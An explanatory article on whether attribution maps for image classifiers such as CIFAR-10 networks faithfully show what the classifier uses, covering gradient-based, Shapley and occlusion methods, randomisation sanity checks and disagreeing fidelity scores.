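# Do explanations of CIFAR-10 image classifiers show what the classifier uses?

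## What an attribution map claims, and how it can be wrong

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "truck", along with a score for every possible label. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples by adjusting thousands or millions of internal numbers, and nobody can tell why a network made a decision by reading those numbers. An attribution map is an attempt to explain the decision by giving each pixel or region of the image a score, meant to measure how much it mattered to the classifier's output. People usually view the map as a heat map, with high-scoring pixels in bright colours, and many researchers call it a saliency map. A procedure that produces such maps is called an attribution method.

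*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan, and says that a doctor who knows which part of the scan led to the prediction can allow for the network's weaknesses. This only works if the network did rely on the highlighted part. If the map highlights a shadow on the lung but the network relied on a printed label in the corner of the scan, the doctor would be worse off than with no map.

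### Why the pictures are so small

Much of the research on whether such maps can be trusted uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels. It has ten classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks), with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but a hundred classes. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits cropped from street photographs, also in colour and 32×32, with roughly 73,000 for training and 26,000 for testing. MNIST, which is older and simpler, contains 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits of 28×28 pixels. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows clothes instead of digits.

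Researchers use CIFAR-10 mostly because experiments on it need relatively little computation. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, picked it because it is well known, hard enough to be interesting, and small enough for many experiments in a reasonable time. Several of the best-known attribution methods first appeared on ImageNet, a much larger collection. Its usual training set has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, and networks commonly take them in at 224×224 pixels. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, needed around 12 days on one graphics card to train a single network on it. Hardware is far faster now, but one pass through ImageNet at that size still involves 26 times as many images as CIFAR-10 and 49 times as many pixels in each, so well over a thousand times the data. Some tests of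 attribution maps require training a new network for every method and every fraction of pixels removed, which a small research group can do on CIFAR-10.

One drawback is that the pixels in these experiments are coarse. A single CIFAR-10 pixel covers about 0.1% of the image, and Tomsett and colleagues consider it comparable to a 9×9 patch of an ImageNet picture, which covers 0.16%. It is closer in size to an ear or a headlight than to a speck.

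### How the methods work

In what follows f(x) is the score that the network gives to the class in question for the image x, and xᵢ is the value of pixel i. (A colour pixel really has three values, so a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, but nothing below depends on that.)

The simplest method is the input gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes as pixel i changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates it with linear models. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would measure its pixel's importance. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but near a given image it can be approximated by a linear function, f(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w is the gradient at that image. The paper takes the absolute value of the gradient and keeps the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. Computing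 the map takes one backward pass through the network.

Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value gives gradient×input, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. The argument for it is that in a weighted sum, weight times value is exactly what the pixel adds to the total. But a pixel with value 0 gets a score of 0 however much it matters. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is 0, the ball can never show up in the map. The paper adds that a sharp edge in the photograph will put an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. Which colour counts as zero depends on the preprocessing. Tomsett and colleagues standardise their images, so zero is the average colour of the dataset rather than black.

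Both methods share a deeper problem, saturation, and Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has a single input: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a standard building block of networks, replaces negative numbers with 0. The score climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from then on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only thing that could have raised the score. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image x′, typically all black, moves in a straight line to the actual image, and adds up the gradients on the way:

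IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-input example, x now gets the full score of 1. More generally, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral. With a black baseline, the black ball's pixels still get scores of zero, because the factor in front of the integral is zero for every black pixel.

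Smilkov and colleagues had a different complaint, which was that gradient maps look like static. They followed the derivative at one pixel while shifting an image by an amount too small to see, and found that it swung sharply. So they average the maps of many noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

Here M is the gradient map and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Noise of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well, and using more than about 50 copies made little difference. Two later variants are SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of the noisy maps, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Both discard the gradient's sign and give a high score to a pixel whose gradient varies widely, even if its positive and negative values cancel in the plain average.

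Guided backpropagation alters the gradient calculation itself. It comes from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), which also reported that a network made only of convolutions and subsampling could match or slightly beat the best results on CIFAR-10. When a network computes a gradient, a signal R travels backwards from the output, and a ReLU lets it through only if the ReLU's own input was positive on the forward pass. Guided backpropagation demands in addition that R be positive:

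R passed back = R if input > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

The pictures are much cleaner, but they no longer show the gradient of the score. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that the method can miss inputs that count against the class.

Grad-CAM, introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), stays away from individual pixels. The last convolutional layer of a network holds a stack of small grids Aᵏ, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the average gradient of the class score over each grid as that grid's weight wₖ, and then computes

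Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

The last step enlarges the result to the size of the image, which produces soft blobs instead of dots. If the last grid in a CIFAR-10 network is 8×8, each cell covers 16 pixels.

The remaining two methods need no gradients. Occlusion covers part of the image and measures how much the classifier's output drops, f(x) − f(x with the part covered). Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs to test whether their network recognised the object or only its surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell steeply when the square covered the dog's face but left the ball visible, and the network predicted "tennis ball" instead.

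Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the n pixels. Let v(T) be the score when only the pixels in the set T are present and some fill value (black, grey, the dataset mean) replaces the others. Then

φᵢ = Σ over all T without i of [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

This is the average amount by which the score rises when pixel i is added, taken over all orders of adding the pixels one at a time. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP values, put six existing methods into one additive family and used game theory to identify a unique solution within it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the solution is unique only after someone chooses v, which means deciding what an absent pixel looks like. An exact calculation also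 has to go through 2ⁿ sets, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible in general beyond about 20 features, and a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels. Every Shapley-style map of such an image therefore either approximates the values or scores patches instead of pixels.

### Two pixels, either of which is enough

It would be natural to run all these methods on one image and ask which map is right. That assumes they are estimates of the same quantity, and a very small example shows that they are not. Take an "image" of two pixels and the score

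f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

The score is 0 when both pixels are 0, and 1 when at least one of them is 1. A cat detector would behave this way if it needed to see only one eye. If the image is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), which pixel does the detector use?

The gradient for the first pixel is 1 − x₂, which is 0 at (1, 1), and by symmetry the gradient for the second pixel is also 0. Gradient×input is therefore (0, 0) as well. Occlusion also returns (0, 0), because either pixel alone is enough for the full score, as in f(0, 1) = 1. Integrated Gradients follows the line (α, α), where the gradient for each pixel is 1 − α, and integrating from 0 to 1 gives ½ for each. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the pixels can be added. The first pixel added raises the score by 1 and the second adds nothing, so the average is again (½, ½).

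None of these calculations contains a mistake. The word "uses" has at least four senses, and the methods divide over them.

| Sense of "uses" | What happens to the image | Result for f at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Local sensitivity | One pixel changes by a tiny amount | (0, 0) |
| Necessity | One pixel goes, the rest stay | (0, 0) |
| Sufficiency | One pixel stays, the rest go | Either pixel alone keeps the score at 1 |
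| Contribution relative to a baseline | The pixels share out f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) | (½, ½) |

An image is redundant when several parts of it each suffice for the same decision. Redundancy is common in photographs, since neighbouring pixels have nearly the same colour and a truck has more than one wheel. It means that a zero in an attribution map may not mean the classifier ignores that pixel. If we add a third pixel that f does ignore, the gradient map becomes (0, 0, 0), which doesn't distinguish the two eyes from the irrelevant pixel. Shrikumar and colleagues made the same point with a small network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to more than 1. At (1, 1), the gradient and guided backpropagation both give zero, and setting either input to 0 doesn't change the output.

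The map (½, ½) separates the eyes from the irrelevant pixel, but it doesn't show whether the detector needs both eyes or only one. Sarpong and Commey work through f = x₁x₂, a detector that needs both pixels, at the same image with the same baseline. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values again give (½, ½), the same map they give for the detector that needs only one eye. Removing one pixel at a time distinguishes the two detectors, giving (0, 0) for the one that needs only one eye and (1, 1) for the one that needs both. When Sarpong and Commey move the baseline to (1, 0), the Integrated Gradients map for x₁x₂ changes to (0, 1), even though the network and image are the same. The new map divides f(1, 1) − f(1, 0), and only the second pixel differs between those two images.

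The two baseline methods can also disagree with each other. Sundararajan and colleagues, who developed Integrated Gradients, give the example of f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients gives the first pixel all the credit, because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the input and so limits the score. Shapley values split the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

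On the two-eye detector, SmoothGrad gives both pixels a score of zero, because each pixel's gradient at a noisy copy of the image is minus the noise in the other pixel, which averages out to zero. The squared and variance forms give each pixel a score of σ², the variance of the added noise. These forms register both eyes, but the size of the score depends only on how much noise the experimenter chose to add.

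One way a map can mislead is by giving scores that are correct in one sense of "uses" when the reader has another in mind. Suppose a gradient method gives some pixels scores of zero, and the reader concludes that the network would do as well without them. The scores measure sensitivity, which is different from whether the network needs each pixel on its own, and different again from whether it needs the pixels as a group. The reader's conclusion is about the group, and it is false for the two-eye detector because deleting both pixels reduces the score to 0.

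### Convincing maps and faithful maps

A map can also look reasonable without matching the network in any sense. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. The paper is about language systems, but its two terms have become standard for images as well. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), states that plausibility is independent both of faithfulness and of whether the model's prediction was correct.

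An explanation can help people at their task even if it is completely unfaithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imagined system that explains a text classifier's predictions by highlighting parts of the text. The system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, and would make better decisions as a result, but they would learn nothing from the highlighting about how the classifier works. Such an explanation is harmless in some settings, but Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing explanation and believes the explanation shows how the model actually reached the prediction.

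They conclude from this that a test of faithfulness must not rely on human judgement of how good an explanation looks. If people could already tell what the model was doing, they wouldn't need the explanation. The same goes for labels that people supply, such as an outline of the dog in the picture. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, its map should highlight the snow, but a test that counts pixels inside the outline would give that map a low score. In a milder case, Sundararajan and colleagues' map for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly highlighted the leaf as well as the insect, and the leaf may well have helped the network.

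Several of the methods above were nevertheless introduced on the evidence that their explanations looked right to people. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that such maps have no ground truth. They inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged whether the highlights fell on the object, and by that standard SmoothGrad consistently beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* cites user studies in which SHAP values matched human intuition better than rival scores. These findings are about plausibility, and they don't rule out a possibility that Smilkov and colleagues raise themselves, that the scattered dots in a raw gradient map accurately mark scattered pixels the network depends on. In that case, smoothing makes the map less accurate even though it looks better.

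Since looking at a map can't settle whether it is right, a test has to change the network or its input. The usual test deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest and checks whether the score falls. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heat maps, and therefore this test, assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. The parts aren't independent in the two-eye detector, because the term −x₁x₂ makes the effect of each input depend on the other. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation is an approximation and will always fail on some input, so they think it is more useful to know how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

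In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) call an attribution faithful only with respect to a particular model, a stated family of interventions and a tolerance. They require agreement, which means that the scores predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance. They also require validity, which means that the model's training covered the altered inputs the interventions produce.

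The two-pixel example shows that we can't judge whether a map is faithful without specifying the family of interventions, so the definition has to include it. We can read a map (a, b) as predicting that deleting the first pixel lowers the score by a, deleting the second lowers it by b, and deleting both lowers it by a + b. The actual drops are 0, 0 and 1. If the family contains only single deletions, (0, 0) is exactly right and (½, ½) is off by ½ each time. With only the double deletion, (½, ½) is exactly right and (0, 0) misses the entire effect. If the family contains all three, no map can be right, because a and b would both have to be 0 but add up to 1. The best compromise is (⅓, ⅓), which is off by ⅓ for every deletion, and none of the methods above produces it.

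Validity isn't an issue in that example, because f is a formula with a sensible value for any input. But for a trained network, an image with a third of its pixels blanked out is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training set, and Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that the score may drop for that reason alone. Madsen and colleagues avoid the problem by training their language model on text in which a special mask symbol hides some of the words, so inputs with missing words resemble its training data. Most image classifiers aren't trained this way, though it isn't hard to do. Simonyan and colleagues zeroed out random parts of their training images for other reasons, so an image with a black patch would not have been out-of-distribution for their network.

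Most people who look at an attribution map want to know about the intact photograph in front of them. A drop in score after deleting pixels is poor evidence for that, because either the lost information or the strangeness of the altered image could have caused it. The validity condition matters for this reason, though it is also convenient for Guide Labs, a company whose own models meet it by design. Someone who wants to know how a classifier copes with damaged images can ignore the condition, because a network's response to a half-blank picture is still that network's response. The alternative to deletion is to keep the changes small. A tiny change to a pixel hardly takes the image away from the training data, and the gradient predicts its effect almost perfectly, but hardly anyone cares about that effect. Madsen and colleagues sort the existing methods along this line: gradients fail on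 agreement, because people have larger changes in mind, and deletion methods fail on validity, because they make larger changes that the network wasn't trained to handle.

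## Maps that hardly change when the network is randomised

A removal test changes the image and leaves the network as it is. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, instead kept the image, replaced the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with random values, and checked whether the map changed. Randomising the weights makes the network's predictions worthless. If the map stays the same, it can't have depended on what the network learned.

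"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses three kinds of randomisation. Cascading randomisation starts with the layer nearest the output and resets one layer after another to random values until nothing learned remains. Independent randomisation resets a single layer and keeps the others intact. The third test shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 might carry the label 2, and trains a new network until it gives the shuffled label for more than 95% of the images. Such a network has memorised its training set and can only guess on new images.

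The ImageNet tests used a published classifier, Inception v3, randomised in 17 steps. Other tests used a small convolutional network and a small fully connected one, each trained separately on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST. The MNIST versions classified 99.2% and 98.7% of test images correctly, respectively. Only the small networks went through the shuffled-label test.

They compared maps using rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps order the pixels, and computed it on both the signed scores and their absolute values. For ImageNet they added two measures. The first was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. The second was the correlation between summaries of the edge directions in each map. To check the scale, they compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with pure noise,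 and every measure averaged within 0.002 of zero.

| Method | Weights randomised from the output down | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, breaks into pieces |
| Gradient×input, Integrated Gradients | Outline of the object stays, signs change at once | Outline stays, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | No visible change | Changes, but still covers most of the digit |

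Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also showed no change when the network's weights were randomised. In another example, guided backpropagation produced almost indistinguishable maps of a child's hand X-ray for a network that estimates the child's age and for the same network with completely random weights.

Part of this result came from a programming error. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) got different guided backpropagation maps and confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps identical even when the randomisation reached the early layers. The X-ray comparison also randomised the early layers, so it may have the same fault. In Sixt and colleagues' runs, the guided backpropagation map still stayed the same when they randomised the last layer. This remains a problem because the last layer turns what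 the network has detected into a decision.

### Outlines without a network

Gradient×input and Integrated Gradients maps of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's shape after several blocks of Inception v3's weights were randomised. The rank correlation with the original maps also stayed high for absolute values, but for signed values it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

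Gradient×input maps from two unrelated networks can be almost perfectly correlated or uncorrelated, depending on whether we keep the signs. Suppose a digit covers a fifth of an MNIST image, with digit pixels at 1 and background pixels at 0, and the two networks have random, unrelated gradients. Both maps are 0 on the background and non-zero on the digit. The rank correlation between them is about 0 if we keep the signs, but about 0.98 if we ignore them, because both maps then rank every digit pixel above every background pixel. The digit's outline comes from the image alone, which Adebayo and colleagues confirmed by multiplying an image by random vectors. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) also reports that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map whatever the weights are.

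An edge detector is a classical image-processing routine that marks sharp changes in brightness, with no training and no access to any classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output for three ImageNet photographs with attribution maps from Inception v3 and found them strikingly similar, especially the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants. Because the edges of a bird lie on the bird, a viewer who expects the classifier to use the bird will find the edge detector's output convincing, even though it contains no information about the classifier. Highlighting the object is therefore not enough to show that an attribution method is right.

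It is less obvious why a plain gradient should ever draw edges, and Adebayo and colleagues work this out for a very small network. It slides one 3×3 filter with weights w over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is then

∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1,

where a is 1 at positions where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a flat region all nine values of a agree, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge some are 1 and others 0, and the gradient takes a different value. None of this requires a trained filter. Deep networks may behave similarly: the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) observes that when the weights become random, the SmoothGrad map of the bird turns into a noisy edge drawing and not into complete noise.

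### How a backward pass can lose the decision

Sixt and colleagues found that guided backpropagation has plenty of company. They tested a family of methods that replace the gradient with some other quantity passed backwards through the network, and all but one ignored the later layers. The best-known member is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with the score of the chosen class and hands it down layer by layer, with each neuron dividing its share among the neurons that fed it. Under one common rule, called z⁺, only positive contributions count. Neuron i passes to neuron j below it the fraction

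[wᵢⱼhⱼ]⁺ / Σₖ [wᵢₖhₖ]⁺

where h is the activity of the lower neuron, w is the weight of the connection and [ ]⁺ replaces negative numbers with 0. These fractions are never negative, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. The trouble comes from doing this many times in a row.

Suppose a network has two neurons in every layer. The first neuron in a layer passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.3 to the second, while the second neuron passes 0.4 and 0.6. An explanation for "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first output neuron, (1, 0), and one for "dog" starts with it all on the second, (0, 1).

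| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.56, 0.44) |

The gap shrinks to three tenths of its size at every layer, and after a dozen layers the two explanations are indistinguishable. Negative weights prevent this. If the 0.4 becomes −0.4, the two starting points become (0.10, 0.35) and (−0.46, −0.01) after three layers, which still point in quite different directions. The ordinary gradient doesn't have this problem because it uses weights of both signs.

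Sixt and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix as more matrices are multiplied together. This matrix has the form cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. Multiplying it by any starting vector v gives (γᵀv)c, which is c scaled by the number γᵀv. The later layers affect the result only through v, so they can change only that number. People rescale a map before they look at it, which removes the effect of the number too.

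The theorem is about infinitely many layers, and convolutions slow the process down because each neuron shares only with its neighbours. To test real networks, they started the backward pass from two random vectors instead of from a class score and computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. On two ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly all the modified methods reached at least 0.99. On a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, the median for the z⁺ rule was within a millionth of 1, so the problem can also affect CIFAR-10 experiments, even with only six layers.

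As a result, the map hardly depends on the class it is supposed to explain. With the z⁺ rule on VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost identical. Across 200 images, the SSIM between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class was very close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, was the only one that didn't converge. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each influence the other as it passes them back through the network. When Sixt and colleagues removed that influence, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that they are right about the cause. Guided backpropagation doesn't fit the theorem exactly, because its extra ReLU acts on the backward signal and makes the backward pass non-linear. For that method,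 they cite an earlier theoretical analysis, which concluded that it tends to reconstruct the input instead of explaining the decision.

One reason so many people missed this, according to Sixt and colleagues, is that images in MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet usually contain an object of only one class. A map that highlights the only object in the picture looks right whichever class the user asked about.

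*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such theories describe known behaviour without predicting anything new. It proposes that these maps show the input information used in the decision rather than a score for each input. Even if that is right, a reader who takes the colours as scores for "cat" will be misled.

### Objections to the test

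Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the similarity between maps to the test images. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network has little else to respond to, so a good method could give similar maps for both. In their causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses.

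They therefore designed three tasks for which the maps of a trained network and a random one ought to differ. In the first, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to distinguish whole digits from halved ones. In the second, images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. They trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the added shape, and both reached 99% accuracy. In the third, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The network for this task reached about 77% accuracy. On all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random networks. On the tasks with two objects, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the one that determined the label.

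This refutes the sweeping claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but not the claim about later layers. Yona and Greenfeld compared networks that differ in every layer, and a method that reads only the early layers could still highlight the espresso if training had made those layers respond more strongly to espressos. Comparing one network's maps for two classes is a harder test, and many methods related to guided backpropagation failed it. The evidence is also mostly example maps, without similarity scores over a dataset. It hasn't restored the method's reputation, since Sarpong and Commey still use it in 2026 as their example of a failed sanity check. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that if both methods pass a carefully designed test, the test gives no reason to prefer one of them.

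A different objection starts from a conflict between the randomisation test and a second test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replaced the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred copies, using three networks. In this test, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did clearly better than the gradient, gradient×input and Integrated Gradients. In the randomisation test, guided backpropagation did worse than all three. Several of these researchers helped invent LRP, so they have a stake in how it is judged, but their arguments can be checked.

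The first of these is that the similarity measures reward noise. One factor in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance of two maps within a window, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the whole factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Binder and colleagues prove the same for rank correlation and for squared error. Gradients of deep ReLU networks are known to resemble noise, so the gradient's good score may come partly from its being noisy.

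They also argue that randomising from the output down leaves much of the network intact, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure. The network is then g(φ(x)), where φ is the untouched lower part and g is the randomised upper part. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel, whatever g is, so a faithful map must give it a low score before and after randomisation. When they randomised everything above layer 12 of a VGG-16, the surface of a lake and a stretch of grass were irrelevant both before and after.

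Strong signals also tend to survive randomisation. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed a neuron with random weights, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. If the first group's total contribution is positive, then by their theorem the chance that the second group contributes more is at most about 3%. Large activations in the lower layers therefore still dominate the map, and they usually come from the conspicuous parts of the picture.

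In networks with skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer, randomising a layer can do even less damage. When one layer near the top of a ResNet-34 was randomised, the 1,000 class scores before and after were clearly correlated. If the network still behaves much as it did, its map should also stay much the same.

These arguments rule out ranking methods by their similarity scores. They also mean that a faint outline surviving randomisation doesn't prove that a method ignores the network. Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the test and would keep it as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation has any effect. Their arguments are a much weaker defence of the methods that give almost the same map for a cat and a spaniel. Some overlap is legitimate because both classes depend on the same lower layers, but the network in that case is fully trained and distinguishes the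 two classes, so nearly identical maps are hard to defend. The blurring test doesn't settle the matter either, because a map that simply outlines the only object in the picture could do well on it.

Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, point out that the original study didn't set the threshold that a yes-or-no check needs. They propose a very lenient one, under which a method is sensitive to a layer if randomising that layer brings the SSIM below 0.99, the level at which people rate two images as practically the same.

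Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. Their Smooth version averages over noisy copies of the input, so that random speckle counts for less. The Efficient version drops similarity measures altogether. It randomises the whole network once and computes

(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

where ξ is the complexity of a map, measured as the entropy of the histogram of its scores. A map with a few strong scores and many near zero has low entropy, and an even spread of scores has high entropy. The idea is that a good method should give a more disordered map for a network that knows nothing. This gets rid of the bias in the similarity measures, but it changes the question. We no longer learn whether the map moved to different pixels, only whether it became messier.

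Papers disagree on how to read the Efficient score, one of the two repaired versions. *REPEAT* (2024) treats a high positive score as better, which matches the formula, while *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) treats a lower score as better. The 2026 paper also found that the original score and both repaired versions were zero or close to zero for Grad-CAM on every network, and concluded that none of the three suits Grad-CAM.

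### Noise would pass

Adebayo and colleagues offered their tests as a way to rule methods out. The dispute showed that an unchanged map counts against a method only if randomisation changes which pixels the network uses. When skip connections or a picture with a single object keep the network using the same part of the image, an unchanged map can still be faithful.

Passing the randomisation test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a method can pass without using the image. Consider a method that seeds a random number generator with the network's weights and colours the pixels with the output. Changing a single weight produces an entirely new map. In Adebayo and colleagues' calibration, pairs of random Gaussian maps had an average rank correlation of 0.0002 and an SSIM of 0.0002, so this method would do about as well as any method could. It would also pass the shuffled-label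 test, because a network trained on shuffled labels has different weights. If the seed included the class, the maps for cat and spaniel would differ completely.

Hedström and colleagues' Efficient test would catch this fake map, because noise is equally disordered before and after randomisation and so scores about zero. But it is easy to build a fake map that passes, by adding noise to the output of an edge detector in proportion to how unsure the network is of its prediction. A trained network is usually confident and a random one usually isn't, so randomisation usually makes the map noisier and raises its entropy. The map depends on the network only through its confidence, which carries no information about which pixels the network used.

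## Fidelity scores that disagree on one CIFAR-10 network

A randomisation test can show that a map ignores part of the network, but it can't rank the maps that pass. To rank them, researchers use numerical scores of faithfulness, most of which come from removal tests. Tomsett and colleagues, who call faithfulness "fidelity", checked these scores. Two scores that both measure faithfulness should agree on the same maps of the same network, and a single score should rank attribution methods in much the same way from one photograph to the next.

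All their experiments used one network, with six convolutional layers in three blocks and a final classification layer. They trained it on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, and it classifies 86% of the test images correctly. For each of the 10,000 test images they made five maps. Four came from attribution methods: the absolute value of the input gradient, gradient×input, deep Taylor decomposition and DeepSHAP. Deep Taylor decomposition is related to layer-wise relevance propagation and gives only positive scores. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values. The fifth map was a baseline from a Sobel edge detector.

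### Three scores for one map

The first score removes pixels one after another, most relevant first (MoRF). Let f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) be the probability of the network's original top class after k removals, and let L be the total number of removals. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ₌₁ᴸ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ]

averaged over all images. Suppose the probability starts at 1 and goes to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 over three removals. The drops are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, so the AOPC is 1.6/4 = 0.4. A map that put the important pixels nearer the top of its list would make the probability fall sooner and get a higher score. Tomsett and colleagues removed up to 100 pixels, about a tenth of the image.

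The second score uses the same formula but removes the least relevant pixels first (LeRF). A good map should get a low AOPC on this score, because the network supposedly doesn't rely on the pixels removed first.

The third score is based on removing one pixel at a time, putting each back before removing the next. If Rᵢ is the map's score for pixel i, and Δᵢ = f(x) − f(x without pixel i), the score for the image is the Pearson correlation between R and Δ. Papers call this score "faithfulness", which is also the name of the property it is meant to measure, so "correlation score" is less confusing. Removing all 1,024 pixels in turn from 10,000 images would have taken too much computing, so Tomsett and colleagues picked 100 positions at random and used the same ones for every image.

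All three scores need a fill value. Earlier papers had used several, mostly without giving a reason. Tomsett and colleagues tried both the dataset's mean colour and a random colour.

### The winner changes with the fill and the order

The MoRF rankings of the same maps for the same network changed with the colour used to replace removed pixels. Gradient×input came first with the mean colour, and DeepSHAP came first with random colours. The gradient and deep Taylor decomposition were indistinguishable with the mean colour, but the gradient was ahead with random colours.

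One likely reason is that replacing pixels with the mean colour matches what gradient×input estimates. The mean colour is 0 in these standardised images, and gradient×input is a linear estimate of how far the score falls when a pixel is set to 0. When the replacement colours are random, gradient×input no longer estimates the fall that the test measures.

LeRF gave the same ranking with both fills, but it was the reverse of the MoRF ranking. The edge detector, which has no information about the network, and deep Taylor decomposition ranked highest, DeepSHAP was third and gradient×input was last. The correlation score averaged close to zero for every map, with the edge detector lowest, and its ranking also depended on the fill value.

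### From one image to the next

These rankings come from averages over 10,000 images, which is enough to make the averages precise. But scores for individual images vary widely, and someone who wants to know why a network misclassified one photograph has only the maps for that photograph, where the rankings may not hold.

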